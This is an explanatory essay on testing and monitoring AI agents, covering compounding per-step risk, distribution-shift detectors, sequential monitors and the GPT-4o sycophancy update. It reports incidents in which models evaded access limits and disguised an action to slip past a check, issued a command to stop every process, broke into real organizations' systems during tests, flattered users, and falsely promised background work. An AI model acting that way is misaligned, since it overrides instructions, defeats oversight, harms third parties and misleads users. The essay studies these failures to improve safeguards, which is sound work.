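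$$1-(1-0.0001)^n.$$

If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one unwanted action is about 1% for a task of 100 steps and 63% for one of 10,000 steps. The longer task contains one unwanted action on average, but some runs have several and 37% have none.

The same arithmetic limits what a clean test can show about longer tasks. If a tester runs 1,000 tasks of 100 steps each and sees no unwanted action, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.003% per step, or 0.3% per task. At that per-step rate, 26% of 10,000-step tasks would include an unwanted action. Lowering the bound for these longer tasks to 1% would take 300 clean runs of the full length, or three million steps, 30 times as many as in the original test.

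An agent's failure rate therefore means little unless it is clear whether the rate is per step or per task. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting both at which steps violations occur and how often a task contains any. It also suggests recording how many steps pass before the first violation, which distinguishes agents that fail immediately from those that fail later.

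### When the steps are not independent

The 63% figure assumes a constant chance of failure. Ord (2025) proposed this model for failed tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long.

Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his later conclusion that the chance of failure probably falls as a task goes on. The analyses behind this view fit a curve for the chance of getting through a task of length $t$ without failing:

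$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives Ord's constant chance of failure, and a lower value means that the chance declines as the task goes on. One analysis found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If unwanted actions followed the same curve, a 1% risk at 100 steps would grow to between 15% and 47% at 10,000 steps, compared with 63% if the chance were constant.

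But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* points out that such a curve can also appear when no task becomes safer as it goes on. The tasks may simply differ in risk. Suppose 1% of tasks contain a tempting shortcut, and the agent has a 1% chance of taking it at every step. In all other tasks it never does anything unwanted. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per step, but the results for long tasks are very different:

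| Source of the risk | 100-step tasks with an unwanted action | 10,000-step tasks with an unwanted action |
|---|---|---|
| Every task is equally risky | 1.0% | 63% |
| Only 1% of tasks are risky | 0.6% | 1% |

A tester who ran each short task once could easily mistake one case for the other. Running each task repeatedly would distinguish the two cases, because in the second the unwanted actions would keep occurring in the same few tasks.

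Other studies suggest that agents are more likely to fail at later steps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an earlier result for a GPT-4 coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Task difficulty could explain part of that difference, since hard tasks cause more failed edits and also make recovery harder.

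*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the independence formula on 23,392 runs by ten models. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to errors that tend to follow one another. That can't be the whole explanation, because at the same average error rate per step, concentrating errors in fewer runs would leave more runs without any. The later steps must also have been riskier, or the longer tasks harder. Success also didn't keep falling with length. The ten models averaged 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones.

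These studies counted wrong steps and failed tasks, but not unwanted actions. An agent can complete a task by doing something its user had forbidden, so task length may affect the two kinds of failure differently.

### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies programs that learn by copying an expert, such as a person steering a car in a racing game. A developer can test such a program by checking how often it makes the expert's choice in situations the expert encountered. But if the program drifts toward the edge of the track, where the expert never went, it has no examples of how to steer back.

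Let $\epsilon$ be the program's error rate in the expert's situations and $T$ the number of steps. In the worst case, the program never recovers from its first mistake. If that mistake comes at step $t$, all $T-t+1$ steps from then on go wrong. The chance that any given step is the first mistake is at most $\epsilon$, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

$$\epsilon\,\bigl(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\bigr) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2.$$

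The bound grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems do have this quadratic growth, so no general proof could replace the bound with a linear one. The table applies the argument to an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

| Steps | Chance of at least one mistake | Expected mistakes with immediate recovery | Expected mistakes with no recovery |
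|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 | about 3,700 |

A program is equally likely to make a first mistake whether or not it can recover, because until then it is still in familiar situations. Its ability to recover affects how much goes wrong afterward, which a test on the expert's situations does not measure.

Ross and colleagues also show when the growth is only linear. If a single mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost, and $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$. The value of $u$ is small if the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. In their method, DAgger, the researchers try to lower $\epsilon$ by running the program, asking the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, adding the answers to the training data and repeating. But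 *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm, including DAgger, can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can consult the expert during training.

Language-model agents sometimes recover from their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), about 30% of runs with a mistake got back on course to solve the task, and 69.5% never did. This is far better than the worst case, but in many runs the agent still continues from a mistaken starting point.

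The same study found that these failures are easy to overlook, since 83.5% of the runs that did not solve the task still ended on a step that looked correct. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) notes that two runs can produce identical final outputs even though one bypassed a security policy or skipped a required user confirmation. Graders who check only the final output would give both runs the same score.

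### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. During limited, monitored use by OpenAI staff, the model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not captured.

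Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when a restriction blocked them. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around the restriction. An agent that gives up after a few minutes never reaches the situations that arise after an hour of failed attempts, so tests designed for such agents could easily leave those situations out.

In one of OpenAI's examples, the model found a significant improvement on a benchmark of research skill. It had been told to share the results only on an internal channel, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access, then published its work. Earlier models had abandoned this part of the task. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the idea and used it.

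In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one to avoid triggering it. The model described what it was doing in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. The check examined each action separately and missed the evasion, which a monitor that read those comments could have caught.

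OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI had found that its models retained instructions less well in long runs, which is one reason risk might rise during a task. The training addressed this problem. Suppose the problem tripled the chance of an unwanted action at each step after step 1,000, from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. About 94% of 10,000-step tasks would then include at least one unwanted action, compared with 63% if the chance had stayed constant. A test of 100-step tasks would give the same result in both cases.

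To check the new safeguards, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. That run did little damage partly by luck, so a severity rating based on the outcome may understate the action's risk.

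OpenAI then restored limited access. By July 20, after several weeks, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the number of sessions, which outsiders would need to calculate an upper bound on the rate of such attempts. A thousand sessions without a serious attempt would give a bound of 0.3% per session, if the monitor missed nothing serious.

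OpenAI also reports that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behavior in real use, a link the old tests lacked, but it gives no figures. Tests built from incidents also cover only situations that have already occurred, and the next model may be persistent in some other way or reach places this one did not.

### Test tasks and ordinary sessions

How long agents work in practice depends on their users as well as on the model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. A developer who watched only the median would have missed this change in the longest sessions,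 where errors have the most room to compound.

The longest sessions grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They still supervised it, but they intervened after it had acted instead of before.

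Tests of agents often leave out this supervision. METR, an independent evaluation organization, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's 45 minutes is the time the agent ran, so the gap between them does not measure a distribution shift. METR's tests involved no human interaction and no real consequences. A low rate of unwanted actions under those conditions might understate the rate among users who ask for riskier things, or overstate the harm where users step in.

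*AlphaEval* (2026) compares research benchmarks with business use more directly. It contains 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business, and it keeps difficulties such as vague specifications and standards that change with the company's needs. It reports that leading agents' performance degraded significantly. In its survey of 27 companies that make AI products, 63% had little confidence that they could tell whether a model update had improved their product. These results concern the quality of the work, so they are only indirect evidence about safety.

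### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying real sessions gives a new agent realistic tasks, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated the tools when they replayed about 120,000 coding sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 served as the new agent, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

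The researchers gave the simulator four kinds of context:

- **The original session.** If the new agent makes the same request as the old one, the simulator can return the same response.
- **The code as it stood at the time.** Commands that need nothing from outside can run on this copy and return real results.
- **A database of past requests and responses.** This provides examples of what each tool's output looks like.
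- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look things up without changing anything.

The simulator can also use the original session to reproduce temporary faults, such as a lost connection. Unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior, so a simulator whose tools always worked could make an agent look safer than it is.

This context raised the share of simulated endings that a judge model mistook for the real ones from 11.6% to 49.5%. A score near 50% means that this judge, on average, could not tell the endings apart, but some simulations may still have been unconvincing. The score would also be 49.5% if the judge always spotted 10% of the simulations and chose the other 90% over the real endings 55% of the time.

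The comparison covered only the last turn of each session, but a long task can involve hundreds of tool calls. If each simulated response had a 1% chance of revealing the simulation, an agent that read 300 of them would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. An agent that recognized the simulation might behave differently.

A realistic simulation can still give the wrong failure rate. For example, a simulated error message can look plausible but omit the detail that would have tempted the agent to misbehave. To check for this, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through simulations of its own sessions and found rates of misbehavior similar to the real ones. This supports the method for an agent that acts in familiar ways. They also published predictions for GPT-5.5, but no matching rates from later use.

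The original session helps the simulator less when the new model takes a very different path. For example, the most serious failures of OpenAI's long-running model came after the point where earlier models had stopped. A replay could start from the same request, but the simulator would have to invent much of what came next.

### When a test reached real organizations

Agent tests can also fail because they are connected to the real world they are supposed to imitate. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*,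 2026).

The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open. Being told they were in a test made the models more dangerous, because they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. Testers usually worry about the opposite effect, that a model will behave better because it recognizes a test.

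The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real, but continued. Another considered the possibility, then reasoned itself back into believing it was in a simulation. The newest stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into this order, since the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

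Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't show how often the models would do the same in ordinary use. The tests asked them to break into systems, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models and says would have blocked these actions. Anthropic now plans stricter checks of its test environments and continuous monitoring of the runs. These controls matter more when simulations are realistic, because a model that can't tell them from real systems may also mistake a real system for a simulation.

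## Detecting that test results no longer apply

OpenAI discovered its long-running model's unwanted actions by watching the model at work. Developers can also routinely check whether old test results still apply to a system in use. The methods for checking this differ mainly in the data they require. Some use only recent inputs, some also use the model's confidence in its answers, and others require the correct answers for a sample of recent cases.

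### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. Such tests work well on single numbers but poorly on raw images, which contain thousands of values. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several ways of reducing images to fewer numbers first. The best overall used the outputs of the classifier that was already in service. For a classifier that recognizes the ten digits, the procedure has four steps:

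1. Run the classifier on 1,000 held-out images from the original data and 1,000 recent ones. For each image, keep the ten probabilities it assigns to the digits.
2. Take one digit at a time and compare its 1,000 old probabilities with its 1,000 new ones. Let $F_{\text{old}}(z)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(z)$ be the shares of images with a probability of at most $z$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them, $\max_z |F_{\text{old}}(z) - F_{\text{new}}(z)|$.
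3. Convert each gap into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed.
4. Raise an alarm if the smallest of the ten p-values is below 0.05/10, or 0.005. Dividing by ten, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of a false alarm across all ten comparisons at 5% or less.

With 1,000 images on each side, a gap of about 8 percentage points for any one digit is enough to raise the alarm.

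Another approach is to train a second model, a domain classifier, to tell old inputs from new ones. The tester trains it on half of the data and scores it on the rest. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Guessing has a less than 1% chance of scoring 54% or higher on 1,000 held-out examples, so a score that high is good evidence of a shift. The examples that the classifier most confidently labels as new also help a person see what has changed.

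Rabanser and colleagues tried both methods on simulated shifts, such as added noise, rotated images and missing digits. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected.

| Recent images | Test on the original classifier's outputs | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 100 | 47 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 79 | 67 |

Shifts that altered only 10% of the images were harder to detect. The test on the classifier's outputs detected 54% of these shifts from 1,000 images and 66% from 10,000. A new file format in 1% of traffic would be even harder to detect this way, but a developer could easily find it by counting file formats.

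### Harmless alarms and missed failures

These tests flag any change they can detect, including harmless ones. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they found a shift. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. In another dataset, the old photos showed objects from one range of angles and the new photos showed them from the opposite range. The test correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new photos.

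Larger samples make the problem worse because they reveal smaller differences. For example, personal use of Claude.ai is more common on weekends, so a test comparing 1,000 weekday conversations with 1,000 weekend ones would almost certainly raise an alarm every week.

To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labeling the examples that look most distinctive of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labeling between one in 1,000 and one in 100 examples. Because these examples are unusual, a low score on them is a reason to investigate but not an estimate of overall accuracy.

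Input tests also cannot detect concept shift. When Messi changed teams, people could still ask about his team in the same words, so comparing prompts would not have revealed that the correct answer had changed. MAUVE, the measure of distance between sets of prompts, has the same limit.

The system can also change while its inputs stay the same. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy as possible sources of drift. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests storing the distribution of a model's responses under set conditions and measuring how far later responses move from it. If a developer sends the same prompts every week and the answers change by more than chance would explain, a change in what users send can't be the cause. People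 still have to judge whether the new answers are worse.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a probability with each answer, and a drop in these probabilities can be an early sign of lower accuracy. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average of these probabilities, so a model that averages 80% is estimated to be 80% accurate. This estimate is often wrong after a shift, because a model that was well calibrated on familiar data may be overconfident on unfamiliar data.

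Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) propose average thresholded confidence (ATC), a way to estimate a model's error rate on unlabeled data, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 held-out images right. The tester finds the confidence threshold, say 0.7, that has exactly 100 of the 1,000 images below it, to match the 100 errors. If 18% of recent, unlabeled images fall below 0.7, the estimated error rate is 18%. The share of images below the threshold must stay equal to the error rate after the shift, but those images don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong.

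The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The Nonliving-26 task is to sort photos into 26 broad classes of object. In the last Nonliving-26 row, the classes are the same but contain kinds of object that were missing from training. For example, a furniture class might contain chairs in training and tables in testing.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
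|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| FMoW satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| RxRx1 cell images | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds of object | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was more accurate than average confidence in all five rows, but it was off by 18 points on new kinds of object, where a developer would most need a reliable estimate.

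Garg and colleagues also prove that no method of this kind can work for every shift, because each relies on some assumption about how the old and new data are related. For example, suppose a clinic treats every cough as flu. At first, 20% of patients have flu, and 90% of those with flu and 30% of the others cough. In total, 42% of patients cough, and the clinic is wrong about 26% of them all. A month later, 60% of patients cough. There are at least two possible explanations:

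- **Label shift.** Flu has become more common, and 50% of patients now have it. The error rate has fallen to 20%.
- **Covariate shift.** More coughing patients are coming in, but a cough is as likely to mean flu as before. The error rate has risen to 36%.

The clinic's records are the same in both cases, so the clinic can't tell whether its rule has become better or worse until it tests some patients for flu.

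Confidence is even harder to use for a chat assistant, because many of its failures don't consist of choosing the wrong option from a fixed set. For example, a model could assign high probability to every word of a reply that flatters the user.

### A detector for harmful shifts in tables

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, try to detect harmful shifts and ignore harmless ones, again without labels for recent data. Prior-fitted networks (PFNs) are the kind of tabular foundation model that Loza and colleagues tested.

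The CALD detector briefly retrains the model's last layers to give the right answers on a small set of familiar, labeled rows while contradicting the model's earlier answers on a batch of new rows. If the batch resembles the familiar rows, these goals conflict and the loss on the labeled rows stays high. If the batch is different, the model can change its answers there without affecting the labeled rows much, so the loss on the labeled rows falls. CALD first runs this procedure 50 times on batches known to be familiar. It then raises an alarm if a new batch produces a labeled-row loss in the lowest 5% of those results.

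The researchers tested CALD with two models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, as it did on seven of the datasets. The table shows their published results, averaged over each group of seven.

| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts (%) | Silence on harmless shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95 | 57 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77 | 47 |
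| The model's confidence alone | 95 | 45 |
| Two-sample test on the model's outputs | 88 | 47 |
| D-MMD, another two-sample test | 94 | 17 |

CALD's advantage is modest on these averages, although Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance of the methods they compared. The better version still raised an alarm for 43% of harmless batches, and confidence alone caught harmful shifts just as often. They also tuned CALD's learning rate for each dataset using examples of the shift, which a real user wouldn't have, though they report similar average performance with a fixed rate.

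With a fixed rate, CALD is guaranteed to raise a false alarm at most about 7% of the time, but only if the inputs haven't changed at all, so the guarantee doesn't cover harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these are hard to ignore because accuracy falls only if more inputs land where the model makes mistakes, while CALD's signal also responds to changes elsewhere. They also exclude pure label shift and concept shift from its scope.

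### Checking the error rate again and again

If a team can get the correct answers for a random sample of recent cases, it can measure the error rate directly and detect an increase from any of these causes. But the answers may come late or for only some cases, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

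Repeated checks also create a statistical problem. Suppose a team tests each week's results for an increase in errors, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Pooling all the data so far and retesting it each week doesn't solve this. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated an ordinary confidence bound designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It met that target when they calculated it once, but when they recalculated it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly rose above 10%.

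The team could instead use a significance level of 0.25% for each of the 20 checks. But it would have to decide the number of checks in advance, and each check would be less likely to detect a real increase.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use bounds that remain valid however often the team looks. Let $U$ be an upper bound on the error rate in the original test, $L_t$ a lower bound on the average error rate over the first $t$ labeled cases in use, and $\epsilon$ the increase the team will tolerate. The monitor raises an alarm when

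$$L_t > U + \epsilon.$$

An ordinary 97.5% bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong at one chosen time, whereas the sequence $L_1, L_2, \dots$ has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong. A false alarm requires $U$ or some $L_t$ to be wrong, so if $U$ also has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

Unlike the input tests, this monitor is designed to ignore harmless shifts. In one experiment, researchers altered handwritten digits in several ways and set a tolerance of 10 points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised an alarm, even though to a person it looked like the mildest change.

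The guarantee against false alarms makes the monitor slow to react to small increases. In one of their simulations, 1,000 held-out examples put $U$ about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If the measured rate were 10% and the tolerance 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm only when there was strong statistical evidence that the error rate had passed 17.5%. An error rate that settled at 16% would probably never raise an alarm, even though it exceeded the intended limit of 15%. A larger original test would bring $U$ closer to the measured rate.

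Because $L_t$ tracks the average since monitoring began, a long good record can also hide a recent problem. If a model errs on 10% of its first 1,000 cases and 30% after that, the overall average takes another 334 cases to pass 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm as soon as any test does. This will eventually produce a false alarm, but if each test has a 0.1% chance of one, the average time until the first is at least 1,000 steps. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay is shorter when the shift is more harmful.

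### Using an automatic grader without trusting it

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed by combining them with labels from another model. Suppose an automatic grader marks 8% of a large sample of replies as failures. On a small sample that people also grade, the grader marks 9% as failures and people mark 6%. The grader is 3 points too high on the small sample, so the corrected estimate for the large sample is 5%. This correction removes the grader's bias on average even if the grader is poor, but a better grader gives a more precise estimate.

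In one experiment, a small language model answered questions that became harder after step 200. At each step, the monitor received one question with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and the combined method raised one at about step 500. When GPT-4.1 was the grader and the reliance on it was adjusted automatically, the alarm came at about step 450.

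The extra labels therefore helped, but the monitor still took 170 steps to react to a large change. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a false-alarm chance of up to 25% by default, and allowing less would lengthen the wait. In a similar experiment on images, a monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm, even though the error rate had passed the limit.

### How many conversations it takes to notice a rare failure

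Errors were common in those experiments. Suppose instead that a harmful kind of reply rises from 10 to 20 per 100,000 conversations. A developer grades the same number of conversations before and after, and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The standard formula for the number in each period is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}.$$

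Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the rise. With $p_1 = 0.0001$ and $p_2 = 0.0002$, the formula gives about 235,000 conversations in each period, with about 24 failures expected before the change and 47 after it. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 conversations in each period.

One person would take about two years to grade 235,000 conversations by hand at one minute each. An automatic grader is much faster, but its mistakes increase the number of conversations needed. If it wrongly flags 10 harmless conversations in every 100,000, the measured rates rise to 20 and 30 per 100,000, and the developer needs about 390,000 conversations in each period. If it instead misses half of the real failures, the measured rates fall to 5 and 10, and the developer needs about 470,000.

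Williams and colleagues had about 200,000 conversations for each of three of their models, so even OpenAI's measurements after release could have missed a doubling at this rate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these monitors work only if someone chose the right thing to measure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its review.

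The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model in training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

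Before release, the offline tests generally looked good, including those of the model's behavior. OpenAI also ran a live trial in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with the old model's. These users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

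Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, early use and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Detecting distribution shift would not have prevented this. The live trial used requests from real users, so its inputs were close to those the model received after release. The problem was that OpenAI measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies, and patterns of use. It had also used such ratings to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in the trial because of that. A larger trial would have measured the same things more precisely.

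A change in use did make the failure more serious. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that the company had not focused on this use. An input monitor might have revealed the trend, but someone would still have had to ask whether it was good for these users that ChatGPT agreed with them, and then write a test for that.

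OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- Problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the live trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

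The first change most directly addresses the actual decision, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had. The change will help only if the company is willing to delay an update that users appear to like.

### Finding unknown failures from users' reactions

In January 2026, OpenAI described a way to search for failures that nobody has thought to test for (Sheahan, 2026, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*). AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations and looked for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The judges then considered whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause this, and grouped similar problems together.

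In one conversation, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. It wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user replied that all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it could not do the work. A grader who saw only the first reply in either conversation could easily have missed the failure.

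Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A worsening mood is therefore a useful clue, but most violations could still occur in other conversations. If mood worsened in one conversation in ten, those conversations would make up only about 18% of all conversations with violations.

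The method could also miss sycophancy, since people may enjoy being flattered. Sheahan reports that the judges found some failures that users seemed not to notice, but these were in conversations where the user's mood had worsened for some reason. In one, a user asked for help with a message begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges examined the conversation only because the message itself sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

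When judging a set of conversations that experts had labeled, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and raised fewer false alarms than the older models o3 and o1. Problems were more common in this set than in ordinary traffic, so in real use a larger share of the flagged conversations would probably be false alarms. After finding a new kind of failure, a developer would still have to grade a random sample of conversations to learn how common it is.

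### A practical order of checks

These checks work best in the order in which a team can act on them, beginning before release:

1. **Let experienced people use the system freely, and give them the power to delay its release.** They can notice failures that no score covers, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o.
2. **Run the new model on recent real inputs.** This can reveal new faults on familiar requests, such as calculator hacking.
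3. **From the first day of use, count the inputs that the test didn't include.** New languages, file types and session lengths are easy to count without labels. This catches gaps in the test's coverage, and a two-sample test can help with less obvious changes.
4. **Send a fixed set of prompts every day.** This catches changes in the model, its tools or the documents it retrieves, even if no one has announced them.
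5. **Grade a random sample of recent cases, and use a sequential test.** This catches an increase in common failures from any cause, including a change in the right answers. A hospital that checked a few hundred alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model could have learned how few were correct.
6. **Use an automatic grader on a much larger sample, and have people check some of its decisions.** This can catch a rise in known failures that are too rare for the smaller sample.
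7. **Search complaints and conversations that went badly.** This can catch failures that aren't on anyone's list, which the team can then add to the earlier checks.

A team that can run only one check after release should usually choose the random sample. It requires people to decide the right answers, but it's the only check on the list that directly measures how often the system fails in ordinary use without relying on another model's judgment.

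## Whether testing can be enough without understanding the model

Grading a random sample of recent cases measures how often a system fails in conditions it has already met. Some researchers doubt that any amount of such evidence can support the claim that a powerful AI system is safe. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A test supports claims only about conditions like those in the test.
2. Real use will include conditions that nobody foresaw.
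3. Some failures in those conditions could be serious.
4. So a claim that the system is safe in use needs something beyond test results.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies this reasoning to AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Developers can't let such a system make lethal mistakes and then correct it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope its good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. He thinks a failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal, so nobody could learn from it. He claims that developers were not on course to solve the problem in time, not that it is impossible in principle.

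In the case Yudkowsky describes, testers deliberately leave out the most important inputs. If they overlook a new file format, they can add it to the next test. But they can only imitate a situation in which a mistake would be catastrophic, and a model that recognizes the imitation may behave differently than it would in the real situation.

OpenAI accepts a milder form of the argument. After its tests missed the unwanted actions of a long-running internal model, OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use and that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. It concluded that developers should combine tests with limited, monitored release, but it did not conclude that they must first understand how the model works.

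### Broad training and narrow claims

How far a test result generalizes depends on which conditions count as similar to those of the test. Models trained on varied data often handle inputs quite unlike those in the test, as pretrained models did on several WILDS datasets. In the Google DeepMind study *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note that large-scale pretraining has generally made models more robust to distribution shift, but that language models remain vulnerable to many of the shifts that occur in production.

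This record is a reason for some optimism about the next shift, but it doesn't provide a numerical bound on errors. Researchers learned how well models generalize by collecting the right answers after each shift and counting the models' errors. Applying those results to an untested condition means assuming that the new shift resembles the old ones.

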